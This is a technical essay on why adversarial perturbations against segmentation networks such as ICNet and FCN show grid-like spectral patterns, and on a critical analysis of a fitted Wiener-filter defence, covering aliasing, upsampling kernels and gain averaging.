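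The gradient 1, 1, 1, 1 has a DFT of 4 in bin 0 and zero elsewhere. The backward step through subsampling by two turns it into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Bin 0 sums the four ones to 4. In bin 4 the wave alternates between +1 and -1, and every one falls on a +1, so this bin is also 4. In the other bins the terms cancel to zero. The original gradient was constant, but half of the new gradient's energy is at the highest frequency the row can represent.

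In most networks a convolution comes just before the subsampling, so in the backward direction it comes just after the zeros are inserted and can smooth them over. In the example, the weights 1/2, 1, 1/2 remove the zeros completely, because each zero receives half of each neighbour and the row becomes eight ones. In frequency terms, these weights multiply bin k by 1 + cos(πk/4), which is 2 in bin 0 and zero in bin 4. They work less well on a gradient that varies. For a single slow wave in bin 1 (and its mirror image, bin 7), the copy that the zeros create in bins 3 and 5 still has 17% of the wave's amplitude after smoothing.

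Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for having a smooth gradient. With subsampling by two, the copy of bin 0 disappears only if the weights at even positions have the same sum as those at odd positions. The weights 1, 1, 1 don't meet this condition. They turn the example into 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, whose spectrum has a peak at the highest frequency one third as high as the peak at frequency zero.

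*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this problem as uneven overlap. If the kernel's width is not a multiple of the stride (the spacing at which the layer applies it), some positions receive more contributions than others. In two dimensions, the unevenness along each axis multiplies, which produces a checkerboard pattern. With a stride of two and a three-by-three kernel, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

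Subsampling an image by a factor of s along both axes produces s by s copies in its spectrum. When several layers subsample, their factors multiply. Three layers that each halve the resolution could leave copies 256 bins apart horizontally and 128 bins apart vertically in the spectrum of a Cityscapes image, though the convolutions between them will weaken some copies more than others.

### Max pooling and average pooling

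The encoder of Kapoor and colleagues' FCN is VGG16, an older classification network that shrinks its feature maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. During backpropagation, the position of the largest value receives the whole gradient and the others receive zero. The zeros don't form a fixed pattern, because the position of the maximum depends on the image. If each window has two values, and either is equally likely to be larger, a constant gradient keeps half its energy at zero frequency on average. The other half spreads over the spectrum, increasing steadily towards the highest frequency without forming a separate peak.

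Average pooling splits the gradient evenly over the window, so a constant gradient remains constant.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter most for a network's decision and often come from the same gradient that an attacker uses. They measured fine detail by the slope of a straight line fitted to the spectrum's amplitude against frequency. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the slope jumped at each max-pooling operation, indicating more high-frequency content, while a version with average pooling behaved clearly differently. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend to the trained one, so the effect comes largely from the architecture. VGG16 gave similar results, which makes them directly relevant to the FCN.

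They also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that the filtered gradient still predicted the network's response to small changes in the image almost as well. So the high-frequency energy that pooling adds to the gradient may do little to mislead the network.

### Aliasing when an image shrinks

Subsampling also causes trouble in the forward direction. The DFT of the shorter row y is

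$$Y_k = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1} X_{k+iN},$$

so frequencies that were N bins apart in x end up in the same bin. This is aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of the row +e, -e, +e, -e, and so on gives +e, +e, +e, and the finest possible ripple becomes a change in average brightness. A perturbation at high frequencies can reach the coarse inner layers of a network in this way. To prevent it, a low-pass filter has to remove everything above half the new sampling rate before the subsampling.

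Resizing by interpolation doesn't include such a filter. Plain linear interpolation computes each new value from the two nearest old ones, no matter how much the row shrinks. If the row shrinks by half and each new value is the average of two neighbours, a wave just above the limit keeps 71% of its amplitude and reappears at a wrong frequency. If the row shrinks to a quarter, linear interpolation uses at most two of every four values. The unused values don't affect the output, so the backward step gives them a slope of zero.

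Resizing layers can therefore leave copies in the gradient, just as plain subsampling does. This could matter a great deal for ICNet, because its input gradient is the sum of the gradients from its three streams, and each stream can add copies at its own spacing.

### What remains after the sign step

The attacks use only the sign of the gradient, which can completely change a checkerboard pattern before it reaches the image. The row 1, 2, 1, 2 loses its pattern and becomes 1, 1, 1, 1 because all its values are positive, but the row 1, 0, 1, 0 stays the same, since the sign of zero is zero.

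In a real gradient, the gaps more often contain small values than exact zeros. If those small values are all negative, as in 1, -0.01, 1, -0.01, the signs are +1, -1, +1, -1 and all of the perturbation's energy moves to the highest frequency. If their signs are random, about a quarter of the energy stays at zero frequency, another quarter goes to the highest frequency, and half spreads evenly over the spectrum. The sign step can therefore erase or exaggerate a faint pattern in the gradient, depending on values that hardly affect the loss.

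Repeating the step recovers some of the lost information about the slope's size. A pixel value whose slope keeps the same sign over 20 steps moves steadily to the limit of the budget, while one whose slope keeps changing sign stays near its starting point.

### Grids and boxes on Cityscapes

Kapoor and colleagues first attacked ICNet on a single street scene, using the momentum attack at a budget of 10. The spectrum of the attacked image had evenly spaced grid points that the clean image's spectrum lacked. They then computed perturbations for all 2,975 training images and averaged the amplitudes of the perturbations' spectra. The grid also appeared in the average, and they report that it was more or less the same for every attacked image.

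Changing the attack's budget (5, 10, 15 or 20) or number of steps (10, 20, 30 or 50) altered the strength of the grid slightly but not its shape. The grid also appeared with every type of attack tested, from erasing a class to mirroring the map, although these attacks have quite different goals. On the FCN, every attack instead produced the box-shaped pattern, which was also consistent across images.

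The gradient of the Mopuri attack passes only through the layers up to the one it attacks. In a further test, reported only in the first version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues varied the attacked layer in ICNet and averaged the spectra over 100 images. The grid became visibly stronger as the attacked layer moved deeper into the network. When they attacked the last layer, the pattern resembled those of the other attacks, which also send their gradient through the whole network. The same test on the FCN produced smaller changes.

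In the 2021 revision, Kapoor and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the interpolation at six places in ICNet, which also changed the pattern. Both tests alter the path of the gradient. Together they are much better evidence that the pattern is linked to the layers than the comparison between ICNet and the FCN, because those two networks differ in many other ways. For instance, Kapoor and colleagues trained the FCN themselves but used a pretrained ICNet.

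### How far resampling explains the patterns

In the first version, Kapoor and colleagues hypothesise that the patterns come from downsampling and upsampling, and they leave a study of individual layer types to future work. They suppose that ICNet's grid comes from merging several streams with many resampling layers, and that the FCN's box comes from having one stream with mostly downsampling layers.

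The derivation above explains the grid better than the box. Zero insertion produces copies of the spectrum at regular intervals, which would look like a grid. But the FCN also shrinks its feature maps several times, so by the same argument its spectrum should show a grid too. Max pooling could explain why the grid is missing, since it scatters the zeros irregularly, but it doesn't explain why the remaining energy forms a box.

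The evidence is also visual. The published spectra use a logarithmic scale, which can make a faint peak look prominent, so they don't show how much of the perturbation's energy lies in the grid. The claim that different attacks produce "the same grid" can also be taken only loosely. The paper lists conv3 as the layer targeted by the standard Mopuri attack, but the layer test showed that the pattern depends on the attacked layer and that conv6 gives the closest match to the other attacks.

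Resampling may not be the only source of high frequencies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) states a theorem that taking a gradient is itself a high-pass operation. For example, differentiating a sine wave scales its amplitude in proportion to its frequency. This effect could strengthen high frequencies in general, but it would not explain peaks at regular intervals.

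*Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) confirms, without relying on pictures of spectra, that perturbations carry traces of the network. It trained a classifier on adversarial images to infer properties of the attacked network, including its architecture type, kernel size, activation function and share of zero weights. It reports accurate results for PGD attacks on a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10. Activation functions do no resampling, so these traces must include more than the grid patterns that resampling produces.

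The best-controlled experiments come from image generation. Generators build a picture from a coarse grid of features, often with transposed convolutions, which insert zeros and then apply a learned kernel. The backward pass of a strided convolution performs the same operation. Odena and colleagues found that a generator with a transposed convolution only in its last layer produced patterns that repeat every two pixels. Using transposed convolutions in the last two layers added patterns that repeat every four pixels. Replacing all of these layers with nearest-neighbour enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution removed the patterns. These effects were already visible in untrained generators with random weights.

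One of Odena and colleagues' experiments is especially close to an adversarial attack. In a generative adversarial network, the generator learns from the gradient of a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell real pictures from generated ones. A discriminator with a stride of two in its first layer left strong two-pixel patterns in the generated pictures, even though the generator had no bias towards them. The patterns were very mild when that layer was an ordinary convolution. So the backward pass through a single layer can leave a pattern in images optimised through it. Odena and colleagues suggest that uneven gradients might also make adversarial examples worse, because a few pixels then have an outsized effect on the output, but they did not investigate this.

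Similar controls would largely settle the question for segmentation. If the layers cause the grid, the spacing of its points should match the network's subsampling factors, and it should also appear with random weights. Shifting the image by a random number of pixels at each attack step should weaken the grid. With subsampling by two, a one-pixel shift reverses the sign of the checkerboard, so the patterns from odd and even shifts would largely cancel. Odena and colleagues note that DeepDream, a program that alters pictures to excite a network's features, reduces its checkerboard patterns the same way.

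### Upsampling and the robustness of segmentation

If resampling leaves flaws that an attacker can exploit, better resampling should make a network more robust. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on the decoder of a segmentation network.

In theory, the ideal way to enlarge a row is to keep its spectrum, fill the new high-frequency bins with zeros and transform back. This is equivalent to zero insertion followed by convolution with a sinc function, a wave that decays on both sides but never ends. Linear interpolation uses a triangular kernel, which weakens frequencies that it should preserve and lets part of the copies through. A larger kernel can come closer to the sinc function, but it has more weights to learn, and the decoder still has to add fine detail that the coarse features don't contain. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore expected larger kernels to help only up to a certain size.

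The experiments used a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network, on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. The network's transposed convolutions normally have 2×2 kernels. The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU) for this baseline and for two larger designs, the second of which adds a small kernel in parallel to preserve local detail. SegPGD is a version of the PGD attack for segmentation, used here with a perturbation budget of 8.

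| Upsampling kernels | Clean images | One-step attack, budget 1 | One-step attack, budget 8 | SegPGD, 3 steps | SegPGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 78.34% | 53.54% | 47.02% | 23.06% | 5.54% |
| 7 × 7 | 78.92% | 56.02% | 49.24% | 26.53% | 7.17% |
| 11 × 11 and 3 × 3 | 79.33% | 58.04% | 51.25% | 27.49% | 7.08% |

The larger kernels help against every attack and don't reduce performance on clean images. After 20 attack steps, though, the mIoU is around 7% at best, so the network is practically useless. Adversarial training doesn't change this much. With one-step adversarial training, the largest design raised the mIoU from 7.6% to 9.4% under the 20-step attack. Kernels larger than about 13 by 13 brought no further gain, even at 31 by 31.

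Comparisons with other upsampling methods are less favourable. Nearest-neighbour enlargement reached 7.65% under the 20-step attack, slightly more than the 7.08% of the largest design, but did worse under the five-step attack (15.34% against 18.15%). Copying the nearest value is a crude method, so its score under the longer attack suggests that cleaner spectra are not the whole reason for the improvement.

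To test whether the extra weights alone made the difference, Agnihotri and colleagues enlarged the kernels in the decoder layers that don't upsample. This made the network less robust. With the upsampling kernels kept at 2 × 2, the mIoU under the one-step attack at budget 8 fell from 47.02% to 42.04% with 7 × 7 kernels, and to 37.91% with 11 × 11 plus 3 × 3 kernels. But they also changed the decoder blocks from a design modelled on ResNet to one modelled on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and this may explain part of the drop.

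These results concern flaws that upsampling leaves in the features on the forward pass, so they don't show that the grid in ICNet's perturbations comes from the decoder. On the backward pass, a transposed convolution filters the gradient and then subsamples it, which folds frequencies together instead of copying them. A larger kernel could make that filtering cleaner too, but Agnihotri and colleagues did not test this by comparing the spectra of the perturbations.

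### Aliasing and errors at object boundaries

Segmentation mistakes cluster at object edges, where features change abruptly and contain many high frequencies. In *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing*, Chen, Gu and Fu (2024) linked these mistakes to the encoder and defined an aliasing score, the share of a feature map's power above the frequency limit of the next downsampling layer.

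The stride alone doesn't determine that limit. A layer that halves the height and width but produces four times as many channels can keep every value and lose nothing. Chen, Gu and Fu therefore use an equivalent sampling rate,

$$\mathrm{ESR} = \frac{1}{s}\,\min\!\left(K,\ \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{out}}}{C_{\text{in}}}}\right),$$

where s is the stride, K the kernel width, and C the number of channels going in and coming out. Frequencies above half this rate count as aliased. A layer with a stride of two, a kernel of two by two and twice as many channels at its output has a rate of 0.71, so its limit is about 0.35 cycles per pixel rather than the 0.25 that the stride alone suggests.

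They tested this on Cityscapes with UPerNet, a segmentation network with a ResNet-50 encoder. Blurring the features with a 3 × 3 kernel before each downsampling reduced the aliasing score from 9.4% to 0.27% and raised the mIoU from 78.1% to 78.8%. A 7 × 7 blur lowered the score further, to 0.14%, but the mIoU fell back to 78.2% because the blur smeared the boundaries. A sharp cut-off in the Fourier domain gave an mIoU of 78.6% at 0.25 cycles per pixel and 79.3% at their own limit of 0.35. The difference supports their formula, although the gains are all small.

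Chen, Gu and Fu also distinguish three kinds of network error: false boundaries, missed boundaries and misplaced boundaries. All three become more common as the aliasing score rises, but only misplaced boundaries are concentrated where the score is high. False and missed boundaries, which the researchers consider more important for driving, are found more often where it is fairly low. Reducing aliasing would therefore probably improve the outline of a pedestrian more than the chance of detecting one.

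The paper tested only random noise, not adversarial attacks. At noise level 10, the mIoU fell from 78.1% to 54.1%. The aliasing score rose from 5.4% to 6.4% in the first stage of the encoder but fell in the two later stages. The paper attributes the fall to damage in the first stage, which leaves the later feature maps with little detail of any kind. That is plausible, but it means a low score can indicate either clean sampling or ruined features. Anyone who used the score to study attacks would face the same ambiguity.

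### Transformer-based networks

Transformers resample images too. ViT-B/16, for example, turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of features using the same learned weights, which is a convolution with a kernel size and stride of 16. In the backward pass, this can leave copies at every sixteenth of the spectrum, or every 128 bins horizontally and 64 vertically for a full Cityscapes image. The patches don't overlap, so uneven overlap can't create a pattern, but the learned weights within a patch can still produce one that repeats from patch to patch.

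Muzellec and colleagues report that in a ViT and ConvNeXt, as in ResNet, attribution maps made from gradients have more high-frequency content than maps made without gradients. A standard ViT has no max pooling, so its high frequencies must have another source, and the patch layer is an obvious candidate. However, these networks were image classifiers, not segmentation models.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested larger upsampling kernels in two transformer-based networks for tasks with an output at every pixel. In Restormer, which removes blur from photographs, the larger kernels raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) under a 20-step PGD attack from 7.58 to 11.48 decibels, but lowered it on clean images from 31.99 to 29.44. In STTR-light, which estimates depth from pairs of images, the average error under attack barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.02 pixels. Their segmentation experiments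 used only convolutional networks.

Chen, Gu and Fu included the Swin transformer in their analysis because it merges patches two by two and doubles the number of channels, which gives the limit of 0.35 cycles per pixel. They also applied their method to Mask2Former, which uses a transformer decoder to outline individual objects. On dark, noisy photographs, its mask score rose from 35.6 to 36.7. The encoder was again a ResNet-50, so the result gives little information about aliasing in a transformer encoder.

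None of these studies computed the spectrum of a perturbation against a transformer-based segmentation network. Such a perturbation may contain a grid with the same spacing as the network's patches, but a designer would have to measure the spectrum before fitting a filter.

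## The Wiener filter and how it is fitted to adversarial noise

A defender who fits one filter in advance has to choose a gain for every frequency bin. A gain below 1 weakens the image along with the perturbation, so the choice is a compromise. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked out which gains minimise the expected squared error between the restored signal and the clean one when the noise is random. Kapoor and colleagues applied his filter to adversarial perturbations. An attacker computes these from the image, so it isn't obvious that Wiener's formula still gives the best gains.

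### The best gain for one frequency bin

In one frequency bin, the defender sees only the sum X + R of the clean image and the perturbation. The filter multiplies this sum by a gain G. Write E for the average over many pairs of images and perturbations. The error to minimise is then

$$E\,|X - G(X+R)|^2.$$

It depends on three averages. Two are the expected powers of the image and the perturbation, $S_X = E|X|^2$ and $S_R = E|R|^2$. The other is the cross-term $C = E[X\overline{R}]$, which differs from zero if the perturbation's wave tends to line up with the image's wave in some fixed way. The expected power of the sum is $S_Y = S_X + S_R + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\,C$. Multiplying out the error and completing the square gives

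$$E\,|X - G(X+R)|^2 = S_Y\left|\,G - \frac{S_X + C}{S_Y}\right|^2 + \frac{S_X S_R - |C|^2}{S_Y}.$$

Only the first term depends on G, and it can't be negative, so the best gain is the one that makes it zero:

$$G = \frac{S_X + C}{S_X + S_R + 2\,\mathrm{Re}\,C}.$$

Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *Wiener Filtering*, derive the same result for signals in time. If image and perturbation are uncorrelated, C is zero and the gain becomes

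$$G = \frac{S_X}{S_X + S_R} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{S_X}{S_R}.$$

Kapoor and colleagues use this formula. The gain is a real number between 0 and 1, so the filter can shrink a wave but can't move its crests. The remaining error is $S_X S_R/(S_X + S_R)$, which equals the gain times the perturbation's power. Without a filter, the error would be the perturbation's full power, so a gain close to 1 barely reduces the error.

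Suppose the perturbation has a power of 100 in each of three bins, while the image's power is 10,000, 100 and 25. The total error is the image content that the filter removes, $(1-G)^2 S_X$, plus the perturbation that it lets through, $G^2 S_R$.

| Image power | SNR | Gain | Image content lost | Perturbation left | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
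| 25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The filter lowers the total error from 300 to 169, and more than half of the remaining error is in the bin where the image is strongest. In bins where the image is strong, the filter leaves a perturbation almost unchanged, because removing it would also remove far more of the image. An attacker who knows about the filter can concentrate the perturbation in those bins.

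### What the squared error counts as equal

The gains in the table are best only if lost image content and leftover perturbation do equal harm. Oppenheim and Verghese give an example in which even the optimal linear filter is useless. A message is multiplied by a random factor that averages zero and is independent of the message. The filter's gain is then zero at every frequency, so it outputs nothing. If the factor is always plus or minus 1, squaring the received signal would at least recover the square of the message.

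For segmentation, a unit of leftover perturbation may well do more harm than a unit of lost contrast, because the attacker computed the perturbation to mislead the network. If it counts λ times as much, the same derivation gives

$$G = \frac{S_X}{S_X + \lambda S_R}.$$

With λ = 10, the gains in the three bins fall to 0.91, 0.09 and 0.02. Each bin's gain is fitted separately, so weighting the whole error in a bin, for example because the network is especially sensitive at that frequency, would not change the gains.

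Clean images need weaker filtering. The filter processes every input the same way, so it needs no attack detector, but it also removes the content in the table's fourth column from unattacked images. If an attacker perturbs only a share p of the frames, the best gain is the one above with λ = p. When one frame in ten is attacked, the gains are 0.999, 0.91 and 0.71. The published filter uses no such weight, so it in effect assumes that every frame is attacked.

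Kapoor and colleagues state a stricter goal, that the filter should return the clean image x from both x and the perturbed image x + r. No linear filter can do this in general, because it would have to map r to zero while leaving x unchanged. That requires a gain of 1 at every frequency where the image has energy and 0 at every frequency where the perturbation has energy, and on street scenes these frequencies overlap.

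### Why the filter is low-pass, with notches for a grid

For a perturbation with a flat spectrum, the falling spectrum of photographs determines the filter's shape. Simoncelli (2005), in *Statistical Modeling of Photographic Images*, writes the image's power as $A/f^{\gamma}$, where f is the spatial frequency, and inserts it into the Wiener formula. Let $f_0$ be the frequency at which image and perturbation have equal power. The gain is then

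$$G(f) = \frac{A/f^{\gamma}}{A/f^{\gamma} + S_R} = \frac{1}{1 + (f/f_0)^{\gamma}}.$$

This is a low-pass filter with a gradual slope. Simoncelli found an exponent γ slightly larger than 2 for five photographs of New York streets. With an exponent of exactly 2, the bins in the table lie at a tenth of $f_0$, at $f_0$ and at twice $f_0$, and the gain at ten times $f_0$ would be 0.01.

$f_0$ falls as the attacker's budget grows. If the perturbation's power is proportional to the square of the budget, doubling the budget quadruples the power and halves $f_0$, so the filter fitted to a stronger attack blurs the image more. Kapoor and colleagues fitted filters for ICNet at budgets of 5 and 10. Under the same assumption, in a bin where image and perturbation have equal power at a budget of 10, the filter for that budget has a gain of 0.5 and the filter for a budget of 5 has a gain of 0.8.

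A grid in the perturbation's spectrum adds notches to this slope. Suppose the image has a power of 400 in some region of the spectrum, and the perturbation has a power of 100 there except at one grid point, where it has 10,000. The gain is 0.8 around the grid point but only 0.04 at the point itself. The notch also removes the image's own content in that bin, but the image loses little if the notches are few and narrow. Copies spaced 256 bins apart horizontally and 128 vertically would produce 64 grid points among the two million spatial frequencies of a Cityscapes image. At the lowest frequencies, where the image is far stronger than the perturbation, a grid point produces hardly any notch.

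A fitted filter has notches that an ordinary blur lacks, so it can suppress a concentrated pattern with less damage to the picture. The benefit depends on how much of the perturbation's energy is in the grid.

### Does adversarial noise fit the assumptions?

The derivation assumes that the perturbation r is added to the image. This is true by definition for an adversarial image, because r is the attacked image minus the clean one. In ordinary noise removal, the same assumption depends on how the camera produces noise and can be wrong.

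Kapoor and colleagues also assume that the image and the perturbation have zero mean. This is reasonable for the image in most frequency bins, because a wave's crests fall in different places in different scenes and the complex values average out. It fails for the bin that holds the average brightness and is doubtful for the lowest vertical frequencies, because nearly every street scene has the sky at the top and the road at the bottom. The formula still holds when the image's mean is not zero, provided the perturbation averages to zero. A perturbation that was the same for every image would violate that condition completely, although a defender who knew the perturbation could subtract it.

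The assumption that the image and the perturbation are uncorrelated is the hardest to defend, but it is weaker than assuming independence. Suppose an attack adds or subtracts a tenth of the image's own wave, whichever raises the loss, and both cases are equally common. The perturbation then depends on the image, but C is zero. The assumption is safe for the Mopuri attack, apart from the question of means, because that attack uses no image.

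For the other attacks, Kapoor and colleagues justify the assumption by transferability, citing *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, an attack transfers if it is computed on one model and also works against a different one. This doesn't imply that the perturbation is uncorrelated with the image. A perturbation that weakens the outline of a pedestrian could mislead many networks because they all use that outline, and it would be strongly correlated with the image. Demontis and colleagues identify two main factors in transferability, the vulnerability of the target model and the complexity of the model used to compute the attack, and both concern the models rather than the image.

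A perturbation that works on many images would be a better argument, since it can't be tailored to any one of them. But in most of Kapoor and colleagues' tests, the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, and we can infer little about these from the existence of perturbations that work on many images.

Evidence from image classifiers supports the assumption more for ordinary networks than for robust ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared the gradients of ImageNet classifiers with the images themselves. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise and little like the image, while those of adversarially trained networks looked much like the image and were concentrated on its edges. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a similar contrast in adversarial images, which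 look noisy for standard models but show features of the attacker's chosen class for robust ones. Kapoor and colleagues used networks with ordinary training, for which ignoring the cross-term is easier to justify than it would be for adversarially trained ones.

A perturbation that looks like noise may still be correlated with the image. Looking like the image doesn't prove a correlation either, because a perturbation could follow every edge with a random sign and still have a C of zero. Robustness is also an unreliable proxy for the correlation in a single image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) compared a network's robustness on each image with how closely the gradient aligned with that image. The two were well correlated on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet.

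A small correlation is enough to matter where the image is strong. In the bin with an image power of 10,000 and a perturbation power of 100, a correlation coefficient (C divided by the square root of the product of the two powers) of -0.3 means that the attack tends to weaken the image's wave. The best gain is then 1.02, which strengthens the wave again. The standard gain of 0.99 weakens it further and leaves an error of 105, compared with 100 for no filter. A coefficient of about -0.05 cancels the filter's benefit in this bin, but the loss is small because the filter reduces the error by only 1% without correlation.

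Kapoor and colleagues did not need to assume any of this, because they already had every training image and its perturbation when they fitted the filter. They could have averaged the product of X and the conjugate of R over the 2,975 pairs and used the general gain. With that many pairs, chance alone would produce correlation coefficients of about 0.02, so a true correlation of 0.1 would be easy to see.

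The formula also assumes that the signals are stationary and the filter is linear. Oppenheim and Verghese derive the filter for stationary signals, whose statistics are the same everywhere. For such signals, the best linear filter applies one gain per frequency. A street scene has smooth road in one place and detailed house fronts in another, so a filter that adapts to each part of the image, such as the local Wiener filter, might do better. Simoncelli reports that for photographs with random noise, non-linear methods that suppress weak local detail and keep strong local detail improve substantially on the linear estimate. A filter built from power spectra alone also ignores the phases, which carry much of the information that makes a picture recognisable.

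### Fitting the filter to attacked images

The formula also needs the power spectra of the image and the perturbation, and at run time the defender knows neither. Kapoor and colleagues therefore estimate the gains in advance from the Cityscapes training images:

1. Attack each of the 2,975 training images with one type of attack and keep the perturbation.
2. Transform the image and the perturbation, and square the magnitudes in each bin.
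3. Calculate the gain SNR/(1 + SNR) for that image in each bin.
4. Average the gains over all training images.
5. Repeat this for the other attacks and average the resulting filters.

Step 4 gives the single-attack filter for an attack type a, and step 5 gives the combined filter for a set of attacks A. In one bin, with N training images,

$$G^{(a)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \frac{\mathrm{SNR}^{(a)}(x)}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^{(a)}(x)}, \qquad G^{(A)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} G^{(a)}.$$

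At run time, the defender transforms the incoming image, multiplies each bin by its stored gain, transforms the result back and passes it to the unchanged network.

The combined filter averages over six attacks with equal weight, regardless of how much damage each does. The six are the momentum attack and the attack of Metzen and colleagues, each in one version aimed at cars and another aimed at pedestrians, plus the iterative mirror attack and the Mopuri attack. A defender who knew which attack was coming could use the filter fitted to that attack. Otherwise, the defender can use the combined filter, or use a single-attack filter and hope that other attacks leave a similar pattern.

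For the FCN, the six attacks also had different budgets. The two momentum attacks and the Mopuri attack used 10, and the other three used 40. If noise power grows with the square of the budget, a bin with an SNR of 1 at a budget of 10 has an SNR of 1/16 at 40. The Wiener filter's gains for that bin are then 0.5 and 0.06, and their average, 0.28, is too low for the weaker attacks and too high for the stronger ones.

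Fitting requires no change to the network, but fitting the combined filter can take about as many passes through a network as training the network did. Six attacks of 20 steps on 2,975 images take 357,000 gradient computations if the defender computes every perturbation afresh. Kapoor and colleagues trained their FCN for 120 epochs on the same images, which also takes 357,000. A single-attack filter takes a sixth of that.

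### Colour as a third dimension

The third index in Kapoor and colleagues' DFT, m, belongs to the colour channels and runs from 0 to 2. For a given spatial frequency, let $X^{\text{red}}$, $X^{\text{green}}$ and $X^{\text{blue}}$ be the ordinary two-dimensional transforms of the three channels. Then

$$X_{k,\ell,m} = X^{\text{red}}_{k,\ell} + e^{-j2\pi m/3}\,X^{\text{green}}_{k,\ell} + e^{-j4\pi m/3}\,X^{\text{blue}}_{k,\ell}.$$

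The m = 0 bins contain the sum of the three channels, which represents brightness. For m = 1 and 2, the three factors add up to zero, so those bins are zero for a grey image and contain only differences between the colour channels.

The transform over the channels lets the filter treat colour differences separately from brightness. Suppose a perturbation changes the red, green and blue values of a pixel by +10, -10 and +10. Its power over the channels is 100 at m = 0 and 400 at each of the other two values, so eight ninths of its energy is in colour differences. The three channels of a photograph usually look alike, so the image has little energy in those bins. The SNR there is therefore low, and the filter removes much of this kind of perturbation with little damage to the image. If a perturbation changes all three channels equally, it has no energy in the colour bins, and the transform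 over the channels doesn't help the filter remove it.

Using the DFT across the colour channels is convenient but not ideal, because it separates them perfectly only if every pair of colours is related in the same way. A filter that used the measured correlations between red, green and blue at each frequency could do at least as well on average.

### Averaging gains is not the same as minimising average error

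Kapoor and colleagues call their averaging "novel and ambitious" because it requires the SNR in each bin to be similar across images and, for the combined filter, across attacks. The consistent grid only partly supports this requirement. It shows that the perturbation's spectrum is similar from image to image, but the SNR also depends on the image's own power, which can vary greatly in any one bin.

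Suppose two images have SNRs of 1 and 99 in some bin, with the same perturbation power. Their gains are 0.5 and 0.99, which average 0.745. To minimise the average error over both images, the filter should instead use the gain calculated from the average powers. The average SNR is 50, so that gain is 50/51, or about 0.98.

If the perturbation's power is 100, a gain of 0.98 leaves an average error of 98 over the two images, while a gain of 0.745 leaves 381, nearly four times the error of 100 with no filter. Almost all of the excess comes from the second image, which has a power of 9,900 in this bin and loses a quarter of its amplitude. The lower gain does help the first image, reducing its error from 96 to 62.

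When the perturbations have equal power, averaging the gains never gives a higher gain than averaging the powers, because the curve SNR/(1 + SNR) flattens as the SNR grows. If the image's power stays fixed and the perturbation's power varies, the error is in the opposite direction, and averaging the gains never gives a lower gain.

The two methods would differ even if all images had the same expected spectrum, because the power in one bin of one image fluctuates widely around its expected value. If the real and imaginary parts of X and R are independent normal random numbers, as they would roughly be for random texture, the average of the individual gains is

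$$E\left[\frac{|X|^2}{|X|^2 + |R|^2}\right] = \frac{s\,(s - 1 - \ln s)}{(s-1)^2},$$

where s is the ratio of the expected powers. For s = 100 this gives 0.96 instead of 0.99, and for s = 0.25 it gives 0.28 instead of 0.2. The averaged filter is flatter than the Wiener filter, suppressing too much where the image is strong and too little where it is weak. In the strong bin of the earlier example, the expected error rises from 99 to 106, which is slightly worse than leaving the bin alone.

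The published measurements suggest that the fitted filters do not minimise the mean squared error. On attacks with a budget of 10, single-attack filters fitted at that budget left a mean squared error of 57.20, while the weaker filters fitted at a budget of 5 left 56.04. If the filters minimised this error, those fitted at a budget of 10 should have done better, apart from differences between the training and validation scenes.

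A larger squared error doesn't necessarily mean a worse segmentation map. In the two-image example, the gain of 0.745 is what one would get by weighting leftover perturbation about 17 times as heavily as lost image content, which could be sensible for a network under attack. But this weight is a side effect of the order in which Kapoor and colleagues averaged, not a deliberate choice, and it differs from bin to bin. A fair test would compare their filter with one made from averaged powers, using the mIoU on both clean and attacked images.

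### The oracle filter is not a limit for all linear filters

As a reference point, Kapoor and colleagues calculate an oracle filter for each image from the true spectra of that image and its perturbation. This filter has no averaging problem, but no defender could build it in practice. Building it also requires, in effect, knowing whether the image has been attacked, because on a clean image the perturbation is zero, so every gain is 1 and the filter returns the image unchanged.

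Kapoor and colleagues describe this filter as optimal for a known image and known noise and use it as an upper limit on performance. But if both really are known, one can do better by allowing complex gains, which also shift the crests of a wave. The gain

$$G = \frac{X}{X + R}$$

turns X + R into X exactly in every bin where X + R is not zero. It is a linear filter with one factor per bin, and its squared error is zero wherever it can be applied. The oracle lowered the mean squared error on ICNet's attacked images only from 78.76 to 47.80. The complex gain is useless as a defence, of course, since anyone who knows X has no need to restore it.

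The oracle isn't the best filter with real gains for a known pair, because it leaves out the cross-term. Let X be 10 and R be -5 in some bin, so that the defender sees 5. The powers are 100 and 25, which gives a gain of 0.8 and an estimate of 4. The squared error is 36, compared with 25 without a filter. A gain of 2 would have recovered X exactly. If R is +5 instead, the defender sees 15, the estimate is 12 and the squared error is 4. The average error over the two cases is 20, which is the value given by the Wiener formula.

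So the oracle is the best choice for someone who knows the power of the image and the perturbation in every bin but not how their phases are related. The gap between the oracle and the fitted filters shows roughly how much is lost without the exact spectra. Other methods could do better than the oracle, especially when the score is mIoU, which the filter doesn't optimise.

### Running cost

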